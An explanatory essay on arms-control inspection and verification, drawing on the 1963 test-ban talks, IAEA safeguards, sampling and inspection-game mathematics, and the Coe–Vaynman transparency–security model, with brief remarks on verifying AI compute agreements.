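# Whether inspections can verify military capabilities, and what this means for AI

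## What inspecting a military capability means

Arms inspection means letting outsiders examine a country's sites, records or equipment to check whether its government is keeping an agreement. States have used it to limit nuclear material, missiles and chemical weapons, and researchers now ask whether something similar could support agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). No inspection regime for AI exists between states, so most knowledge of inspection comes from older weapons. The nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 are a good first example because they failed over the number of inspections.

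The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish a distant underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his country's offer, as the American envoy reported in a telegram reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The negotiators turned to a narrower ban that needed no inspection. The treaty that the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Underground tests then became routine, as *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003)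 describes.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that no technical expert had produced either. The records of the talks mostly support this, but they show that the dispute was also about what instruments and inspectors could detect, and what else the inspectors would learn while they were in the country.

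### Detecting an underground test

An analyst could often recognise an earthquake from seismic records, for instance by its depth, but proving that a tremor was a bomb was harder. American officials saw no prospect of doing so by seismic means alone, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* at the Geneva disarmament talks. Inspectors at the site might determine whether it was a bomb by flying low over the area, searching the ground and drilling for radioactive debris.

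The need for such teams depended on how many tremors remained unexplained. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) summarises what Congress heard that March. The Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more a year. Seismologists could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes and find some sign of an earthquake in another 75, which left 75 unidentified. Officials could discount some of these because of their location, or because intelligence sources had cleared them. On this basis the administration proposed seven inspections.

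No calculation connects the figure of 75 to the figure of seven visits. In February William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had given lower figures to John McCone, the director of the CIA, who recorded them in *Memorandum for the File* (State Department, 1963). Foster expected 40 or 50 suspect events a year and thought that intelligence might eliminate as many as half. If so, seven visits would have covered roughly a third of the remaining events, and three visits about one in seven or eight. Foster also told McCone that the Soviets could set off explosions of up to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) in granite, two in limestone, and ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, without a reasonable prospect of detection.

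The number of inspections the United States asked for had been falling for years. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* recounts that experts who met in Geneva in 1958 expected perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year. The later American quota of 20 was meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified events. Washington then lowered its request to between eight and ten, and later to seven, and credited better seismology. The Soviet side concluded that the old figures had never had any foundation. At Geneva the Romanian delegate quoted American politicians who admitted that the early calculations had used earthquake records from 1932 to 1936 and had magnified the number of earthquakes. The American delegate's answer was that his government worked with the data it had. The Romanian had a point, since the Federation of American Scientists reported that Soviet earthquakes resembling an explosion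 of a given size were two or three times rarer than experts had expected.

### What else the inspectors would see

Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, complained that the argument over numbers had not answered the question "the number of what?" His delegation gave a detailed answer on 13 March, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963). The side that wanted an inspection would first submit data from at least four seismic stations to locate the event, and state that it could not identify it as natural under the agreed criteria. It could then send a team of 20 to 28 people. Fourteen would be technical experts from the opposing nuclear side, which would also provide the chief, and the others would come from countries outside both military alliances. The team could move freely within an ellipse of 500 square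 kilometres, at most 30 kilometres long. It would bring its own instruments, and the host would lend helicopters and trucks and could send as many observers as there were inspectors.

A team like that would see more than craters and boreholes. The American plan let the host exclude a sensitive defence installation from the inspection area if it explained why in a report. The inspectors could then work around the installation or cancel the visit without losing one of their seven inspections, and their government could leave the treaty if the host abused the exclusion. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, had already offered to accept any reasonable precaution to stop inspectors from spying on their way to the site.

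None of this satisfied Khrushchev, who often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* of its documents on the period. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of American motives had some basis. Burr and Montford find that the Eisenhower administration had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Access that proves compliance may also reveal facts that help the other side attack or compete, a difficulty that arms-control scholars call the transparency–security trade-off.

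### How much doubt to accept

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko asking how data from automatic seismic stations would change the quota. Foster doubted that there was any exact quantitative relationship and added that political judgments came into play. But he had one practical objection to a quota of three visits. The inspecting side would have to save one until almost the end of the year, in case something suspicious happened late, and so would have only two to use before then.

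Americans disagreed among themselves at least as sharply. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, judged that having no treaty was riskier than having one. Defenders of the treaty had conceded that a single test might escape notice and that they would probably, but not certainly, detect a series. Senator Thomas Dodd refused to compare the two risks. For him, the lack of a guarantee against cheating outweighed everything else. Inside the government, *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* reported that the proposed system now looked statistically unsound.

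Better seismology would not have ended this argument. A state might muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. Daley describes how opponents of the ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to dig and what the cheater would suffer if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much proof either side required.

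The two governments may also have been closer than their public positions suggested. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections a year, or even five, if the Soviets agreed on how the teams would work. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had already offered two to four. Dean, who had spoken without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev accepted by April that this was "an honest misunderstanding". The two governments were then perhaps two inspections a year apart, but neither closed the gap.

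### Capability, compliance and the means of checking

A military capability is what a state's weapons, materials and know-how would allow it to do. Compliance is the narrower matter of whether the state keeps to the terms of an agreement. McCone noticed that the proposed test ban did not provide for inspecting laboratories. Soviet scientists could have prepared designs for a future test series without exploding anything, so the Soviet Union could have increased its capability while complying with the ban.

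Checking a military capability usually starts with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it has and where. In January 1963, for example, the Soviet negotiator Fedorenko gave his American counterpart, Foster, a list of 73 permanent seismic stations whose data the Soviet Union was willing to share. In an inspection, the party gives others access to its sites, records, equipment or staff so that they can compare the declaration with what they find.

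Governments also watch each other without permission, using satellites, intercepted communications and spies. This is unilateral monitoring, which treaties often call "national technical means". Foster counted on intercepted messages to rule out many of the suspect tremors. McCone objected that the Soviets could eliminate that source by building land lines. Any method that depends on the other side's habits can fail if those habits change.

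Verification is a government's judgment, based on all of this evidence, about whether a party is keeping the agreement. Inspection can contribute a great deal to that judgment or nothing. The 1963 treaty, for example, has no inspectors, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made better national monitoring one of their conditions for supporting it.

The best-known inspectorate today belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires every member except the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency reports to a board of member governments, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot force its way into a country.

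Inspections differ in what triggers them. A routine inspection follows an agreed programme at declared sites, where an IAEA inspector might compare a plant's records with the material in its storage. The agency can ask for a special inspection when the information it gets from a state is not enough to do its job. In 1993 it asked North Korea for access to two sites at Yongbyon, and North Korea refused. A challenge inspection begins with another government's suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, entitles any member to demand one at any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first twenty-five years. The visits that the United States wanted in 1963 were closest to challenge inspections, except that each side would have had a fixed number per year.

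### Presence, absence and performance

The difficulty of an inspection depends heavily on what the inspector has to establish. The easiest task is to confirm that a declared item is present. The 1963 plan included seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, built to an agreed specification and equipped with sealed instruments. Foreign personnel would have visited up to eight times a year to collect the data and check the equipment. They would have known where to go and what they should find there.

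Confirming that nothing else exists is much harder, because there is no natural limit to where inspectors would have to search. A team that found no trace of a bomb in one ellipse would have cleared only that ellipse. Seven ellipses add up to 3,500 square kilometres, less than 1/5,000 of Soviet territory, so inspectors would have depended on seismic data to choose where to look. Kennedy rejected Khrushchev's suggestion that teams visit only earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor where earthquakes are rare would be the most suspicious. Even so, Foster's staff thought the Soviets could probably hide one or a few small tests, but not a meaningful series.

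Inspectors find it hardest to establish how well something works. In their February conversation, Foster and McCone discussed a fusion bomb under development at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore. The laboratory had a device of limited effectiveness and would need six or eight tests to turn it into a weapon, which would also have limited effectiveness. If its own designers had to explode it to learn what it could do, a foreign inspector could hardly have found out by looking at it. Demonstrating it would have broken the ban that the inspector was there to check.

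### The equivalent objects in AI

Inspecting AI means checking chips, calculations and the models that result. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. Compute is the calculation they do, counted in operations (FLOP). A training run is the large calculation that produces a model, and model weights are the resulting numbers, which anyone who obtains the file can copy. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and ban undeclared ones. Inspectors would then have to confirm that declared chips are where their owner says and that no secret run is under way. They still would not know how capable a model is, since developers can get more from the same compute through better algorithms, or improve a finished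 model by using more compute when it answers. Daley accepts this limit and treats compute as a warning indicator.

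## How inspectors reach a finding and how sure they can be

The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962 and has since worked out in detail how to turn a government's declaration into a finding. The agency calls its checks on nuclear material "safeguards". According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the agency aims to give other governments credible rather than absolute assurance that a state is keeping its agreement, and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection.

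### From declaration to conclusion

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It sends the agency an initial report listing this material and a questionnaire describing each plant. Inspectors then check the plants against these descriptions, because they need to know where material enters, where it leaves, and how someone might remove it unnoticed.

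The next step is accounting, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator records what enters and leaves each area of a plant, and at the end of the accounting period measures what remains. The difference between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be zero for countable items such as fuel assemblies (or, in a future agreement, AI chips). Plants that handle powders and liquids rarely get zero because every measurement has some error. The agency therefore estimates the result's standard deviation, which describes how far measurement error alone would typically move it, and treats a result more than two or three standard deviations from zero as significant.

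Large plants are a problem for this method. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 kg of plutonium and inspectors investigate any shortfall above 20 kg. If someone removed 8 kg, which the agency treats as enough for a bomb, the shortfall would exceed 20 kg only about 12% of the time. They would have to take about 33 kg for the chance to reach 90%. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then investigate more operators who had taken nothing.

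An operator might also remove material without changing the records. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring a container that material was taken from, so they choose containers at random and compare their own measurements with the operator's records.

Between visits, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the inspected material is. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. At some reactors, radiation detectors count the used fuel bundles as they leave the core. As long as the record is unbroken, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. Inspectors remeasure the material to check whether any is missing. This requires access, which they have lacked for much of Iran's uranium since 2025.

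Environmental swabs can reveal undeclared work. One inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth while a second handles everything else. Before they start, they swab their own hands and clothing in case they are carrying particles from another plant. A laboratory can then dissolve the whole cloth to find the average composition of the uranium or plutonium on it, or examine single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

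Inspectors still have to explain how an unexpected particle got where they found it. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Robert Kelley's (2023) account of inspections he took part in, describes how inspectors in South Africa unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site. They traced it to a workshop where staff had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium, and where one had contaminated the other.

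Finally, the agency evaluates everything it knows about the state and publishes a conclusion each year. The strongest conclusion it can reach is the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, produced undeclared material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. For some states the conclusion is narrower. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency's conclusion covered only the items to which it had applied safeguards. These three states keep other nuclear material outside the system.

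### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss of material matters. The agency uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Both depend on the type of material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) can go into a weapon without further enrichment. A state would first have to enrich ordinary reactor uranium further or use it in a reactor to make plutonium.

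The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gave the same quantities and conversion times, and added goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or scrap | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or scrap | 1 month |
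| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that a cheating state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, a prepared state could finish the plutonium metal parts in ten days, and inspectors who met their one-month goal for plutonium metal might arrive almost three weeks too late to prevent it.

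The 2001 goals applied to states without a broader conclusion, and the agency could accept slower detection in states that had one. The agency now plans its work state by state. Analysts map every technically plausible route by which a country could acquire one significant quantity, without judging whether its government intends to try. They then choose inspections to cover the steps on those routes.

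### What a sample can establish

Suppose that a store holds 100 containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium. A government that wants 8 kg could empty five of them and leave the records as they were. Inspectors choose some containers at random and measure the contents. Their chance of choosing at least one falsified container is

detection = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of containers, d the number falsified and n the number opened. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n containers from N, and C(N−d, n) is the number of ways to choose n genuine ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that inspectors miss every falsified container. If they open 37 of the 100, that chance is about 9%, so the chance of detection is about 91%.

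The agency plans its samples with a simpler approximation, n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where β is the chance of failure it will accept. With β at 10%, the formula gives 36.9, which inspectors round up to 37. The agency calls a 90% chance of detection high, 50% medium and 20% low. In this store, a medium chance would take 13 containers and a low chance five. A 99% chance would take 61, and inspectors would have to open 96 to be certain of choosing a falsified one.

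All of this assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified container when they measure it. An empty one is easy to recognise, so the government might instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 containers. Inspectors who opened only five would then have a 97% chance of choosing at least one of the 50, but they would have to notice that 160 grams were missing from a container that should hold 1.6 kg. They therefore use quick tests on some of the containers they sample, to find large shortages, and slower, more precise measurements on others, to find small ones.

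### Correctness and completeness

The 91% applies only to the containers on the list. Suppose there is a violation, with an even chance of being at a declared site, and inspectors cannot find it anywhere else. Their overall chance of detecting it is then half of 91%, or about 45%. Opening all 100 containers would raise that only to 50%.

A clean result is also less reassuring than it looks, because it gives inspectors good evidence about the store but almost none about the rest of the country. On the same assumptions, if they open 37 containers and find nothing wrong, the probability that the violation is somewhere else rises from 50% to about 91%.

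A declaration is correct if its entries are true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Correctness is easier to check because the declaration gives inspectors a list they can sample at random. They have no such list of undeclared sites, so they cannot calculate how many more visits would give them a 90% chance of finding one.

Until the early 1990s the agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Iraq's hidden programme, exposed after the 1991 war, showed how much this approach could miss. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American national laboratory, traces the agency's reforms to its experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The main result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement.

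A state with an Additional Protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the plants that concentrate the ore, and uranium imported for non-nuclear uses. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places outside their routine inspections and can take swabs at locations they specify. They cannot take swabs across a wide area until the agency's board has approved the method and they have consulted the state.

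These powers help because a secret plant needs ore, equipment and staff, any of which may conflict with what the state has reported. If they gave inspectors a 30% chance of finding an undeclared violation in the earlier example, the overall chance of detection would rise from 45% to about 60%. The 30% is invented, and the agency has no formula for the real figure like the one it has for a store of containers.

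The agency draws the broader conclusion only for states that have an Additional Protocol in force. It can then inspect some declared sites less. A government that stole used reactor fuel would still need a plant to extract the plutonium, so the theft is less worrying once inspectors are reasonably confident that no secret plant exists.

### How much detection deters cheating

A 45% chance of detection may sound poor, but it could be enough to stop a government from cheating. Researchers study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector tries to catch violations and the inspected party decides whether to commit one. In a simple version, a government gains b if it cheats undetected, loses f if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If the probability of detection is p, cheating gives it on average

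(1 − p)b − pf

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when p is greater than b/(b + f).

The first case is a government that depends on foreign trade. It wants a bomb but expects the sanctions that follow exposure to do it four times as much harm as the bomb would do it good. With b = 1 and f = 4, the threshold is 20%, so the 45% chance in the earlier example is more than enough. If the government could cheat only at the declared store, inspectors could deter it by opening five containers.

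Now suppose a government fears invasion and sees a bomb as its only protection. It is already under sanctions and has little more to lose, so b = 9 and f = 1, which puts the threshold at 90%. Inspectors who opened 37 containers would barely exceed that at the declared store. If the government could cheat just as easily elsewhere, inspectors could not deter it even by opening every container, because their overall chance of detection would never exceed 50%.

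In the second case, other governments might do more than the inspectors, who influence only the probability of detection. If those governments reduced the value of a bomb from 9 to 1, perhaps with a convincing security guarantee, the threshold would fall to 50%. They could also threaten a heavier penalty.

The condition is hard to apply because nobody outside the government knows b or f, and the government may misjudge p. The timing of detection also affects f, because other states may hesitate to punish a country that already has a weapon. The simple model ignores whatever an honest state gives up by letting inspectors in.

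### North Korea and South Africa

In 1992 the agency was checking the first full declarations of two countries with secret nuclear histories, and in both cases the figures were inconsistent.

North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel. The inspectors' samples contradicted this and pointed to more separation than it had reported. A laboratory can estimate when plutonium was separated by measuring the ratio of americium to plutonium-241, one of plutonium's isotopes. Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium, which then builds up as the plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of 14.35 years.

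Samples established that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium it left out, so the agency asked for the special inspection at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and inspectors could not determine how incomplete the declaration was. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

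Kelley argues that the agency has in practice forfeited its right to special inspections by not using it. He counts this request and one in Romania in 1992 as minor exceptions in about 50 years. The agency prefers what he calls transparency visits, which both sides can describe as voluntary. These visits avoid a confrontation but depend on the state's consent.

South Africa gave that consent. It had built seven nuclear explosive devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, when it joined the treaty. Its initial report listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium but not the uranium's past purpose, which the agreement did not require it to state. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2014 chapter by Olli Heinonen, describes the inspectors' report of September 1992, which noted "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 accounts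 of two enrichment plants but did not mention any sign of a weapons programme. Outside observers had guessed where the uranium came from, and the South African president, F. W. de Klerk, publicly confirmed their guess in March 1993.

His government then invited the agency to any site connected with the programme, and offered access to other places case by case. It granted all the inspectors' requests to visit other industrial and scientific organisations. The two sides agreed to exclude only two subjects from the investigation: foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, and the military systems that could have delivered the bombs. Kelley thinks neither exclusion prevented the inspectors from resolving the case.

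The inspectors' main difficulty was that South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons programme's records along with the weapons, so they had to reconstruct the programme's history from the surviving documents, the former staff, the sites and the uranium itself. Kelley, the agency's only vetted weapons engineer, investigated the claims about the weapons in about 30 person-days of fieldwork. His colleagues spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium accounts. By September 1993 the inspectors could conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the declared stock, once they included the material that had gone into the weapons.

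The nuclear accounts provided an independent check on what South Africans told the inspectors. If the government had kept back enough uranium for a bomb, it would have had to understate the plant's past production by the same amount. But measurement error limited that check, and Kelley judges that the statements about weapons proved true "as far as could be determined". He also played a central part in the work he was assessing. Outsiders would struggle to review that work, because in the late 1990s the agency lost its files on the daily operations, and it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

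Inspectors understood South Africa's dismantlement and main stocks within six months, and the agency finished checking the country's initial report by 1995, but it did not draw its broader conclusion until 2010. Part of the delay was legal, because South Africa did not adopt an Additional Protocol until 2002. Even so, a cooperative state with a small, finished programme needed many years to satisfy the agency.

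### Who decides what is adequate

The agency could have demanded more from South Africa, or settled for less. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher examined this kind of choice in nuclear test-ban talks from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administrations. She found that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy had shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Daley takes from her work the view that what counts as adequate verification is a political judgment, and he applies it to the inspection quotas of 1963.

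Official standards leave room for judgment. According to Gleason (2024), American policy requires verification to be "effective" rather than perfect. Effective verification includes the ability to detect violations in a timely manner, and someone has to decide what is timely. The IAEA also has to choose its detection probabilities. Its 2001 glossary gave 90% and 20% as the ones in use, and by 2022 it had added 50%. Inspectors can use the sampling formula to calculate how much of their time each level requires, but not to determine which level a government should want.

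If adequacy is political, we would expect governments to sometimes apply different standards to similar evidence. Kelley's comparison of South Africa and Libya is a good example. Under the agency's rules, any state that complies with its safeguards agreement may in theory hold weapon-grade uranium. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium after its disarmament and used it to produce medical isotopes. Libya, which gave up a much less advanced programme in 2003, had to surrender even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Kelley attributes the difference to pressure from other governments, which trusted South Africa but not Libya.

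American treaty debates provide weaker evidence. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for such treaties, cited a report that many Republican senators were holding New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, to a different standard than they had applied to George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty. The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own, but its supporters could rely on inspections under the first START treaty. Those inspections had ended by the time the Senate considered New START, so the change in standard may partly have reflected a real loss of information.

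People can also disagree without being inconsistent. In the exchange *Wellen and Ford* (2010), the former American official Christopher Ford suggested that conservatives tend to trust an adversary's good faith a bit less. In terms of the inspection game, two senators might accept the same estimate of p and still disagree about whether it exceeds b/(b + f), because they have different views of what the other government wants and fears, and seismologists and nuclear accountants can't settle that difference.

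A comparison across treaties also supports the argument. An analysis in AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, scores treaties by the intensity of their verification. The first START treaty scores 58.69 and New START 56.84, against 18.82 for the Biological Weapons Convention and 13.82 for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed. The analysis concludes that the politics of the negotiations explains the exceptional scores better than the danger of the weapons does. Another possible explanation is that some weapons are harder to inspect for. Daley points out that biological weapons work is hard to distinguish from ordinary biotechnology, and that this made the political disputes over inspecting it harder.

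Still, technical knowledge can change what governments ask for, as it did when better seismology led Washington to lower its test-ban quota. Gallagher's argument convincingly explains how governments choose among the options that the evidence leaves open, but those options are limited. In the example of the 100 containers, a government could decide that a 45% chance of detection was adequate, but it could not raise that chance to 90% by inspecting the declared store more closely.

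## Why a state that complies may still keep inspectors out

The inspection game leaves out what inspectors learn about matters outside the agreement. A government with no forbidden weapons might still refuse inspectors because they could help an enemy locate its command posts or discover that its army is short of ammunition. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

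Two rivals could in principle negotiate the result that an arms race would produce, and save the cost of the race. They usually don't, seemingly because each fears that the other would cheat in secret. A government can show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect, and Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why governments so often refuse.

### A model of two rivals

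In the model, two states, A and B, bargain over something both want, such as territory. B may try to arm, and A wants to prevent this. In each period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. The conflict could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up by A, since all are costly ways to limit what B gains by arming. B decides whether to allow monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it chooses whether to pay for an attempt to arm.

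If state B tries to acquire new weapons and succeeds, state A learns immediately, because B wants to use them as a bargaining tool. If B fails, satellites and spies give A some chance of detecting the attempt, and inspections give it a better one. But letting inspectors in may weaken B in a conflict, because they can identify targets, recruit agents or notice flaws in B's defences.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm if A lets it. B stays closed because A would use what it learned to attack or to offer B less. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B is not trying to conceal its arming, which A already expects.

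A deal would save both sides the cost of arming and conflict. B would stop trying to arm, and A would give B a larger share as long as A detected no cheating. If unilateral monitoring is good enough, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise, B has to open itself to inspections, and the deal must meet the two conditions in Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3. The table lists the symbols in simplified notation, with values for an invented example.

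| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much each side values the next period, compared with the present one | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value the two sides share if they never arm or fight | 10 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that fails | 0.2 without inspections |
| F | What A gets from a conflict while B is open | 5.5, plus any advantage from inspections |
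| G | What B gets from a conflict while it is open | 3, minus the same amount |
| H | What B gets once it is newly armed | 8 |
| L | What B gets without a deal | 3 |

The transparency requirement ensures that B does not cheat in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(H − G) − k, where S = 1/(1 − δ) − F − G

S is what the two sides together would lose if the deal collapsed into conflict, and it is the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying. The left side of the inequality is this reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating, either because its attempt succeeds and A sees the new weapons, or because the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from an attempt, minus the cost. (This version applies when A would punish B by starting a conflict while B is still open. If A would do better by simply ending the deal, the values without a deal replace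 F and G.)

The security requirement ensures that neither side prefers to break the deal openly:

1 + δF − k + δ[λH + (1 − λ)L] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The deal must give each side at least as much as it would get by leaving. A could use what its inspectors had learned and start a conflict in the next period, which is worth δF to A. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth −k + δ[λH + (1 − λ)L] to B. The sum of these two amounts and the 1 that the sides share in the current period therefore cannot exceed the total available. As inspectors learn more, F rises and less is left for B.

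### A worked example

With the values in the table, A and B would go straight to conflict if they had no deal. A would get 5.5 and B would get 3, so they would waste 1.5 of the 10 they could have shared. To reach a deal without inspections, A's unilateral monitoring would have to detect about 49% of failed attempts. It detects only 20%, so a deal requires B to let inspectors in.

Suppose first that inspectors learn little apart from whether B is arming. Raising the chance of detection from 0 to 1 would move only 0.5 of conflict value from B to A. At a detection level of 0.6, up 0.4 from the starting level, F is 5.7 and G is 2.8. B's expected loss from cheating is then 0.918, more than its expected gain of 0.836, so B has no incentive to cheat. The left side of the security requirement is 9.63, below 10. Any detection level above about 0.52 would work, including certain detection.

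Now suppose the same inspections reveal much more, so that raising detection from 0 to 1 would move 3 units of conflict value. At a detection level of 0.6, F is 6.7 and G is 1.8. B's expected gain from cheating has risen to 1.016, which exceeds its expected loss, still 0.918. The left side of the security requirement is 10.53, which is more than the two sides have to share, so the deal fails both conditions. A would need a detection level of at least 0.78 to deter B from cheating, but B could not safely allow more than 0.40.

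At 0.78, A could get about 7.24 by attacking, so B would have to leave A at least that much to keep the peace. B would then have at most about 2.76, less than the 3 it could get by shutting out the inspectors and fighting. The shift also explains why A needs more detection than before. B risks losing the same amount if it cheats, but fighting while open to inspectors is now worth less to B, so it would gain more from new weapons. With these numbers, no level of inspection can support a deal if inspections would shift more than about 1.56.

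B would give up arming if A could credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learned, but A cannot. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal. This holds however much B would gain from new weapons, and even if inspectors were not certain to detect arming. Coe and Vaynman think the same problem explains why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its weapons programmes.

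The result depends on some simplifications. The model assumes that A never gets a false alarm, and the authors accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. It also assumes that a state always reveals a successful attempt to arm, which is doubtful, since South Africa kept its nuclear devices secret until after it had dismantled them. The assumption that only B can arm matters less, because when both sides can arm and inspect each other, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

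### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

The example takes the military value of what inspectors learn as given. In practice, two properties of a technology strongly influence how much access inspectors need and how much they see.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on what the object looks like, whether armies and companies make it differently, where its owners put it, and how quickly they could convert it. Inspectors need more access if a weapon looks like a civilian product. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors will see many things unrelated to the agreement.

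| What outsiders must check | Can they tell military from civilian use? | What else would inspectors see? | Usual way of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes | Little | Satellites |
| Warships | Yes | A lot, because shipyards build many kinds of vessel | Unilateral monitoring |
| Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium | Not from outside | Little about other forces | IAEA inspections |
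| Work on a nuclear warhead | With difficulty | A lot, because it could happen at many military bases | Mostly indirect, by accounting for the material |
| Fermenters | With difficulty | Commercial secrets and defensive research | No inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention |

Inspecting the production of nuclear bomb material exposes less of a country's military than inspecting work on warheads. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and slow to produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors have to enter a plant to tell whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. Turning the material into a warhead takes less space and time, and a government could pass the work off as testing conventional explosives. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a ban on this second stage would need more intrusive inspections,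 many of them at military bases. They say the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern because it provided for thorough monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

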